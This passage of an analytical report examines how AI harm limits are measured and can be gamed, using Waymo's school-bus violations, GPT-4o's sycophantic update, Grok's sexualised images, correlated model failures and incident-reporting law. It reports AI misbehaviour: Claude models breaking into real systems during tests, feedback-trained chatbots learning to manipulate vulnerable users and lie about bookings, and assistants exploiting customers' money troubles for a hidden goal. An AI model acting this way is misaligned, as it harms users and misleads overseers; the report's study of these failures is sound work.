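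More reports came from Austin, where school buses have cameras that record drivers who fail to stop. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, the school district had documented 19 violations by late November and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo declined.

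Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo updated the software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

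The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

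The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo waited, then the Waymo passed it too, and another vehicle followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones in Austin.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure matches the district's count from a year earlier and may leave out later cases. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

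The real case is much milder than the hypothetical one, because these were traffic violations and no child was killed or injured. (A Waymo did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but NHTSA describes a child running out from behind a parked car, with no school bus involved.) Human drivers commit the same violation, as five apparently did in Austin that morning. The case therefore doesn't show that Waymo transferred risk to schoolchildren.

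A crash rate leaves out violations that don't end in a collision. None of the Waymo violations involved one, so none would have raised the company's crashes per mile, even if a child had jumped out of the way.

Counting violations per mile would not help much either. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving around two million miles a week, so the rate was below one per million miles. Almost all of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. If a car met one every 10,000 miles, one violation per million miles would mean it failed to stop properly in 1% of encounters. The risk to children depends on violations per encounter, but neither Waymo's recall report nor the NTSB's account gives the number of encounters.

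Without that number, it is hard to tell whether Waymo's cars are worse than humans at this task. According to Koopman, Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers even before the fixes. He roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show the calculation. Waymo's safety board considered how often humans illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

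Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one driver. Twelve citations among 3,067 vehicles is one for every 256 cars, which would be unremarkable if each car had its own driver. But the cars ran the same software, so they could also count as a single driver with 12 citations in seven weeks. Koopman takes the second view. He argues that a human with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that could force a fleet off the road. However, no human drives two million miles a week, and a fixed points limit would eventually suspend any large enough fleet. A fairer system would measure points relative to the number of school buses the fleet had encountered.

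### Britain's draft safety principles

The British government has proposed rules that cover average safety, the risk to groups and the behaviour of each vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires it to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government's ten draft principles, published in June 2026, include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

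The consultation ran until September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology industry body ITS UK, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. By early December the government did not appear to have published its own response.

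The draft tests how a vehicle behaves and sets no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government gives several reasons. Britain has no large fleets of self-driving vehicles, so trials would not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle met a target. A fair benchmark would be hard to set because risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late, because a minister has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has driven many miles on public roads.

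The government considered requiring more than careful and competent driving, but decided that a higher standard would be hard to define and would delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it expects from them. The standard it chose is already above the human average in the IIHS study, because the draft says comparisons should use drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

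A behaviour test can detect a fault like Waymo's before anyone is hurt, because an examiner needs only to see a car drive past a stopped school bus. The fault would not affect the crash rate until it caused a collision. But the government assumes that vehicles which behave well will also make roads safer overall, and a car could pass every test yet crash more often in situations that nobody thought to include. A test before authorisation would miss a fault introduced by a later update, as Waymo's was. The Act therefore also requires ministers to monitor and report on the fleet's performance every year.

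Under the sixth principle, which is meant to limit risk transfer, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate", and the word seems to allow some increase. Elsewhere in the consultation, the government takes the stricter position that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. A fleet that halved total deaths but raised the risk to cyclists by 5% would fail the stricter standard but might satisfy the draft principle.

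## What changes when many failures share one cause?

Waymo's cars began passing school buses because they all received the same faulty software. A common cause like this doesn't necessarily raise the expected number of harms, but it allows many more of them to happen at once.

Suppose two systems are each expected to harm 100 people a year. In the first, failures are independent, so the yearly total stays close to 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The second has a 1% chance each year of a single event that harms 10,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. A limit on average harm treats the two alike, even though the second has a standard deviation of 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

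The second system will usually have the better record. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without harming anyone, while the first will cause more than 100 harms in almost half of all years. But to be able to compensate every victim in 99.9% of years, an operator would need money for about 130 people with the first system and 10,000 with the second.

A third system shows how a limit per deployment differs from a limit per event. Each of its 100 deployments has its own 1% chance per year of a fault that harms 100 customers. Suppose the second system's rare event also harms 100 customers in each of 100 deployments.

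| | Independent failures | Deployments fail separately | All deployments fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | about 100 | about 995 |
| Chance that a given deployment has 100 harms | almost zero | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 harms in total | almost zero | almost zero | 1% |

A rule that no deployment may have more than a 0.1% chance of 100 harms excludes both systems on the right but doesn't distinguish between them. A rule that no single event may harm more than 1,000 people excludes only the last system.

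It takes very little correlation to produce the last column. If each of N users has a chance p of suffering harm, and the correlation between any two users is ρ, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If each of a million users has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a failure, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 10 when ρ, the correlation between any two users' failures, is zero, and about 1,000 when ρ is 0.01. Comparing a few pairs of users would not reveal such a weak correlation.

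Someone who cares only about the number of victims could reasonably be indifferent between these systems. But 10,000 people who need help in the same week may overwhelm services that could have helped 100 people spread over a year. Some safety regulators therefore use societal risk curves, which permit larger accidents only if they are less frequent.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's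 early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Not all of them would have used GPT-4o or received a harmful reply, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many did.

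A monthly average can hide a short spike in harmful replies. Suppose 0.1% of replies are normally harmful, and an update raises the rate to 2% for four days. The average over a 30-day month is about 0.35%, which meets a limit of 0.5% even though the rate was four times the limit during those four days.

A fault that affects many users should be easy to find in a small test. If an update makes 5% of replies sycophantic, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain about 50 sycophantic ones. OpenAI ran such a test, but the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and behaviour. Sycophancy tends to please people, so their approval was poor evidence that the model was safe. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

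OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the ratings look good, and may let volunteers try some models first. A slower release would also limit how many users a single fault reaches. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of users until it noticed the problem, about 5 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of 500 million. This works only if the company can recognise the fault in the smaller group.

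A common cause also has an advantage, because one repair can end all the failures. OpenAI had to restore only one model, whereas 500 million unrelated faults would have needed separate repairs.

### Grok's sexualised images

The GPT-4o update mainly affected the people using it, but when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images around the start of 2026, the victims were mostly other people. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a newly released editing feature that let users alter pictures of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini". Fedorczyk (2026), a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that Grok could also post the results publicly on X, the social network it is built into.

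The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH estimated that Grok produced just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate set of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people presented as women.

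These counts of sexualised images do not establish how many lacked the consent of the person shown, or how many victims there were. Three million images could show three million people once each or 30,000 people 100 times each. A measure of harm to users would miss most of this harm, because the users received the images they asked for.

Thousands of people chose to make these images, so there was no single malfunction, but everyone used the same feature with the same weak safeguards. A limit on each user would not have capped the total, because if 500,000 people had each made only two such images, there would still have been a million.

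One mistake in a test can also cause several failures. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Under a limit on harm per test run, each break-in would count separately, even where the same setup error had made several possible.

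### When different systems fail the same people

Failures can also coincide across companies that have never shared an update. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for cases in which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. An example is a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. They measure it as a ratio:

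homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

The ratio is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of 1,000 qualified applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the applicants, or one person. If they all reject the same 20 people, the ratio is 20. If they make exactly the same mistakes, all three reject the same 100 people and the ratio is 100. Each employer's error rate is 10% throughout, so a limit that allows that rate would permit any of these outcomes.

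Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make failures coincide. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, even when their error rates were nearly identical. The results were mixed for models that shared a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In the image tests, failures overlapped most among models built without one. The overlap was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a ceiling on harm to each group could miss people whom every system fails.

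Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial services that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. They compared three services on each of 11 datasets. All three failed together more often than independence predicted on every dataset, including these two:

| Test | Failure rates of the three services | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
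|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | about 5 |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% | about 260 |

The ratio is far higher for spoken commands, although all three services failed on a much smaller share of recordings. Accurate systems can have very high ratios because they would almost never fail together if their failures were independent. A limit on homogenization therefore needs to cap the share of people whom every system fails, whether or not it also caps the ratio.

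Toups and colleagues found that failure by the most accurate service was the strongest predictor that all three had failed. After it failed, the chance that all had failed rose by 37 percentage points, compared with about 16 after the least accurate service failed. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because the chance that all fail given that one has equals the chance that all fail divided by that service's own failure rate. The service with the lowest failure rate therefore always gives the highest result. For spoken digits, the result is 59% (12.9/21.7) for the best service and 27% (12.9/47.2) for the worst. The finding still matters to users, because someone failed by the best service has little to gain by switching.

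Improving one service did little for the people whom all three services failed. When a service improved between 2020 and 2022, cases that the other two also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. For example, the error rate of Amazon's service on one set of Chinese restaurant reviews fell by 2.5% in a year. The service corrected 78 of the reviews that all three had misclassified, but began to misclassify 78 others that the other two already got wrong.

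Human decisions can be just as uniform. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on photographs of skin lesions, the doctors' mistakes coincided more than the models' did. But the models' excess of joint failures was largest for the darkest skin, a pattern the researchers did not find in the doctors.

### Newer tests on language models

The services in these studies predate today's language models, but researchers have since found shared errors in those models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

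In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates, so these rejections were not necessarily all errors.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two invented job applicants, varying one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models preferred the rival in most trials. If the models' preferences were independent, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The models' base versions, which had only learned from large bodies of text, excluded 5.6%. After the further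 training that prepares models for use, they excluded 17.3%.

Most of the increase seems to come from the models getting better at the task. After the further training, they gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, so they agreed more often on which candidate was weaker. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Because the models share this bias, an older applicant can't escape it by applying to a firm that uses another company's model. The test used short invented profiles and mid-sized models, so the rates may differ in real hiring.

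When every firm rejects the same applicants, the total number of people hired may not fall. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each hiring one person, so 30 applicants would be left out however the firms chose. When all the firms used the same model, the successful applicants ended up at firms they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. But applying to more firms helped less. A person who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose independently, and only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

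Another objection is that systems may fail together simply because some cases are hard. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and two models each fail on 40% of the hard ones and never on the easy ones. Each model fails on 20% of all questions, so independence predicts that both will fail on 4%. But if their mistakes on the hard questions are unrelated, both fail on 8%. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed earlier data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed.

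But researchers usually infer difficulty from how many models get a question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, questions in that blind spot will look hard. Jo and colleagues found that a group of OpenAI models appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone, and correlated once other models were added for comparison. They conclude that which explanation is right cannot be determined from the data.

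The cause of shared failures matters less for a harm budget than for research, because a person whom every system rejects is shut out either way. But it does affect the remedy, since adding a different model may help if the cause is shared training but not if the case is hard for any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to find models that differ, by measuring how well pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions compress together, which reflects similarities in how the text is built. Models with less similar text were modestly less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

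### What reporting laws count as one incident

A limit per event depends on what counts as an event. The GPT-4o update could be one event, or as many events as there were harmful replies. Laws on reporting AI incidents face the same choice, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examine how they make it. They compare two AI laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in the financial sector. This is how they read the rules as of April 2026:

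| Law | Thresholds for a reportable incident | Does it combine related cases? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | For mass harm, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Some other incidents need less harm, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls needs none | No. It refers to "a single incident" |
| EU AI Act | Usually harm that has already happened, such as serious harm to one person's health | It recognises risks that spread "at scale" but gives no method for detecting patterns |
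| DORA | Several measures, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration and two or more EU countries | Yes, when they have the same root cause |

Suppose a faulty update leads 60 people to seriously injure themselves, each in a separate conversation. Under the AI Act, each injury might qualify as a serious incident, but on Gomez and colleagues' reading, nothing would require anyone to add them up. Even if SB 53 covered this kind of harm, the injuries would pass its threshold of 50 only if they counted as a single incident. A rule like DORA's would combine them because they came from the same update, but DORA's own threshold of 100,000 clients would be far too high here because it was designed for disruptions to financial services.

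Combining cases can also make a record look better, as the composite entries in the AI Incident Database showed, so a report needs to give both the number of causes and the number of people harmed.

It can also be hard to decide which cases share a cause. Counting "trained on internet text" as a root cause would put almost every chatbot failure in one incident, while counting only an identical line of code would combine very few failures. Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of root cause (a technical fault, a capability of the model, or the context of its use), each with its own time window.

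Cases at different companies are even harder to combine. Suppose ten operators use the same model and a fault in it affects 20,000 of each operator's clients. Every operator is below a threshold of 100,000, although the total is 200,000. Someone would need data from all ten to see the total.

### Ten incidents and a proposed tolerance

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. Under these criteria, five cases called for a full response, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude.

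The difficult cases, Grok's images and psychological harm from chatbots, involved many small harms that added up. A single image or conversation fell below the severity threshold, and it was often impossible to say whether a particular person would have come to harm without the chatbot. Both cases qualified for a full response only after the criteria had grouped related events.

Even that result depends on judgement. A case needs a severity of at least four out of five to pass on those grounds. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases met this threshold when taken as a whole, but that neither scored above three in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Distress and loss of dignity did not fit categories designed for deaths and financial losses, and the scale had no way to combine moderate harm in several categories.

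In their account of psychological harm, they cite about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The OpenAI figure behind this, 0.07% of users, covers only possible psychosis or mania, and it counts people in distress whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

Gomez and colleagues call harms like these "standing conditions". They affect large populations continuously and have no clear start or end, so a rule written for separate events handles them badly. If the rule requires a report whenever harm crosses borders, a chatbot with users in every country triggers it permanently, which makes the reports useless. These harms never trigger the rule if it requires a distinct event.

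They propose monitoring these harms against a tolerance instead, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed an agreed level. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, then set the levels that require a report. A report could be required when harm spikes suddenly, rises steadily or crosses a fixed threshold.

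This kind of monitoring is good for finding common causes. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week with people in crisis and mishandles 2% of them. If those failures are independent, the weekly total will be about 20,000, with a standard deviation of 140. A week with 21,000 failures is seven standard deviations above normal, so a bad update is a much more likely explanation than chance. The increase is only a twentieth of the usual total, and nobody would notice it by reading individual conversations.

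An alarm for spikes would never go off if the chatbot mishandled 20,000 conversations every week. It could also miss a gradual rise, since a failure rate growing by 2% a month would double in about three years without triggering an alarm set for a 10% monthly rise. The other two triggers are meant for these cases, but whoever sets the fixed threshold must decide how much continuing harm is acceptable.

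Gomez and colleagues warn that if developers make that decision separately, each will in effect choose its own baseline. Developers also hold nearly all the data and have the least incentive to report what they find, so Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting.

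## Can a limit be met without reducing harm?

A limit on harm can be met without reducing harm because it restricts only one number. That number can stay low if harm moves to people who count for little in it, or if the denominator grows, and either can happen without anyone intending it.

### Where an optimiser puts the harm

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be as useful as possible while harming at most 0.1% of users a month. The chatbot has three groups of 100,000 users, so the limit allows it to harm up to 300 people a month. A strict safety filter would prevent all the harm but also block some useful replies, and the company can relax the filter by any amount in each group. Removing it from any one group would harm 300 people in that group. This would allow 90,000 more useful replies in group 1, 60,000 in group 2 or 30,000 in group 3.

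The company therefore provides 300 useful replies for each person harmed in group 1, 200 in group 2 and 100 in group 3. To get the most from its allowance, it accepts harm first in the group with the most useful replies per person harmed, and moves to the next group only when it can gain no more there.

| Limits on people harmed | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Useful replies gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
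| 300 in total | 300 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |
| 300 in total, 150 per group | 150 | 150 | 0 | 75,000 |
| 300 in total, 100 per group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60,000 |

With only the total limit, 0.3% of group 1 suffers harm and nobody else does. This is the highest rate that an average limit of 0.1% can permit for a third of the users. The calculation used no information about group 1's members except their benefit per harm. They receive the extra useful replies, but if the company were maximising revenue instead, they could bear all the harm and gain nothing.

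Adding a limit for each group spreads the harm without reducing it. A limit of 150 per group loses a sixth of the useful replies, and a limit of 100 loses a third. The loss depends on how much the groups differ. When they differ only slightly, a total limit alone still allows the harm to concentrate in one group, but preventing this loses few useful replies. For example, if each harm brought 101, 100 and 99 useful replies in the three groups, all 300 harms would still fall in group 1 under the total limit alone, but spreading them equally would lose only 1% of the useful replies.

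The example assumes that every harm in a group brings the same benefit. If each additional harm brings less benefit than the last, the best allocation is less extreme. For instance, if useful replies grew with the square root of the number of people harmed, with the groups still in the ratio 3:2:1, the 300 harms would divide into about 193, 86 and 21.

Optimisation also favours harm that the company fails to count. Suppose its classifier misses half the harm in group 2. The company would then see 400 useful replies for each harm it counted there, so it would remove the filter in group 2 first and then relax it halfway in group 1. It would count 300 people harmed, exactly the limit, but 450 people would actually be harmed.

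### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A model can learn in training to target a group much smaller than a third of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The experiment tested whether a model would learn to be harmful only where harm won approval, though it set no limit on harm.

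The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A second model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the main model on both. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

In one of the four settings, users discussed problems such as gambling, drug use or violence with a chatbot therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one conversation, a trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine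 from work to sell was more like a temporary loan.

If 2% of users are gameable, a limit of 2% of users harmed would permit a model to harm all of them. When 2% of users were gameable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the trained model, which scored no differently from the original.

The model could also choose its targets using a cue other than gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. A company that checked harm by age, sex and language would not find such a group. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It targeted users less precisely, and 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the other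 users.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that the booking had succeeded, which would have counted as an improvement under a limit on false statements. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

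These experiments used 2024 models and no real users, and later work suggests the result depends on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with half the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, but more when the chatbot gave general advice or discussed politics. Further tests suggested that the therapist role made larger models more cautious, but that they were also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that invited approval. Two models without safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone did not protect users.

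The reward permitted harm without requiring it, because replies that asked the user a question also tended to score well in the therapy and advice settings. But a model's early behaviour poorly predicted the effect of training. Three models from the same family all began the therapy setting with no gap between the two kinds of user, and one ended up with a larger gap than smaller models in the family.

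Training can also spread harm instead of concentrating it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users. Between none and half of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdicts as the correct answers.

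When the training data did not show what each user wanted, the model became more likely to side with all users. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation, the model endorsed an additional 3 to 4 percent of at-fault posters, measured in percentage points. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect users. Endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

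When training stated what each user wanted, the model endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of at-fault users with other goals. These changes could cancel out in an average. Suppose a model endorses 34% of at-fault users before training, and a quarter of them want validation. If the rate rises to 96% for that quarter and falls by about 21 points for the rest, the average stays at 34%. Zhang and colleagues measured falls of 5 to 33 points, depending on the training run and the model that judged the replies.

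Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with real users, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. This shows that training on approval changes a real product most in emotional conversations, but not that the chatbot targeted vulnerable people.

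### Four ways to lower a rate without preventing harm

The simplest way to meet a limit without reducing harm is to dilute the rate with harmless activity. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, the rate is 0.1%. Adding 100,000 harmless conversations lowers it to 0.05%, even though there are still 100 harmful ones. The share of users harmed stays the same if existing users had the extra conversations, but it falls if new users did. Harmless steps can dilute an agent's per-step rate in the same way, as the per-step proof and the AgentDojo test illustrated.

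Splitting conversations enlarges the denominator, as dividing an agent's task into shorter episodes does. Suppose 1,000 users have one long conversation each, and 50 of these contain a single harmful reply. The rate is 5% of conversations. If the chatbot ends each conversation after a tenth of its length and the user starts another, there are 10,000 conversations, and 0.5% contain harm. The share of harmful replies is unchanged, and 5% of users are still harmed. Splitting lowers the rate less when harm runs through the whole conversation. If every part of those 50 contained harm, the rate would still be 5%.

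Conversations could be split by accident. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. If users responded by starting new ones, the chatbot's rate of harm per conversation could fall without it becoming any safer.

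A limit per calendar month resets on the first of the month. With a limit of 100 harms, a service could cause 100 on 31 January and 100 on 1 February and comply in both months. A limit on any 30 consecutive days would prohibit this. A limit per release has the same problem. Four releases in a month, each allowed 100 harms, could cause 400, while a monthly limit on the whole service would allow only 100. A monthly count for each user also resets, so only a cumulative count shows the total harm to someone who is harmed repeatedly.

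The remaining method is offsetting, in which one part of a system uses another part's spare allowance. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system for monitoring AI risk that divides a risk budget among a system's data, hardware and models. Suppose the allowances are 30, 30 and 40, and the actual risks are 10, 10 and 70. The total of 90 is within the budget of 100, but the models have used 75% more than their share. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that meeting the total is therefore not enough, so their system also sets a separate limit for each component.

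Those separate limits depend on assigning each harm to the right component. Banerjee and Raju describe their division as a working allocation, since the components interact and behaviour alone may not show which one caused the harm. An operator could therefore comply by attributing some of the model's harm to its data. Offsetting between components is also less troubling than offsetting between people, because a fall in one group's risk does not compensate another group for a rise. If the same users face the same total risk, it may matter little to them whether it comes from the data or the model.

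### When use really grows

A falling harm rate can also be an improvement, even if total harm stays the same. If use doubles and the number of harmful conversations stays at 100, people get twice as much use from the service for the same harm, and the average conversation is half as risky. A fixed limit on total harm doesn't account for this. A service at its limit of 100 harms would have to cut its rate by 90% to grow tenfold, even if its new users were leaving a more dangerous competitor.

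Driverless taxis show how a fixed limit on total crashes could make people less safe. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 192. If Waymo drove another 50 million miles at the same rate, its total would reach 128 and break a fixed limit of 100. If human drivers drove those extra miles instead, Waymo would stay within the limit, but there would be about 192 crashes over those miles instead of 64. A company could also get around a fixed limit by splitting in two and claiming two allowances.

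A rate therefore fairly measures how safe each use is, as long as the new use resembles the old. Reporting rates by topic helps to check whether it does. Suppose 10,000 of the original 100,000 conversations were about health, and all 100 harmful conversations were among them, so the health rate was 1%. If the extra 100,000 conversations are about spreadsheets and none are harmful, the overall rate halves but the health rate stays at 1%. If health conversations instead double to 20,000 and the number of harmful ones stays the same, the health rate falls to 0.5%, which is a real improvement unless the new questions are much easier. An operator could still dilute the health rate with trivial questions about vitamins, so each category has to be narrow enough that the conversations in it carry similar risks.

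Even with an honest improvement in the rate, total harm rises if use grows faster than the rate falls.

### Deliberate gaming and side effects of training

An operator games a limit if it cuts conversations short to improve its figures, or delays a risky release until a new period begins. The figures can also improve without gaming, because a popular feature attracts harmless traffic or badly served users leave. The chatbots that learned to target gameable users did so because of how researchers rewarded them, though nobody instructed them to find vulnerable people. Even a reward designed to prevent harm may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues found that a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

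Deliberate aims and side effects can also combine. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

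Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. To measure this targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical ones who said it was not an issue. In nine open models, the hidden goal raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money. If 5% of customers mentioned money trouble, that difference would add only about half a percentage point to the average over all customers.

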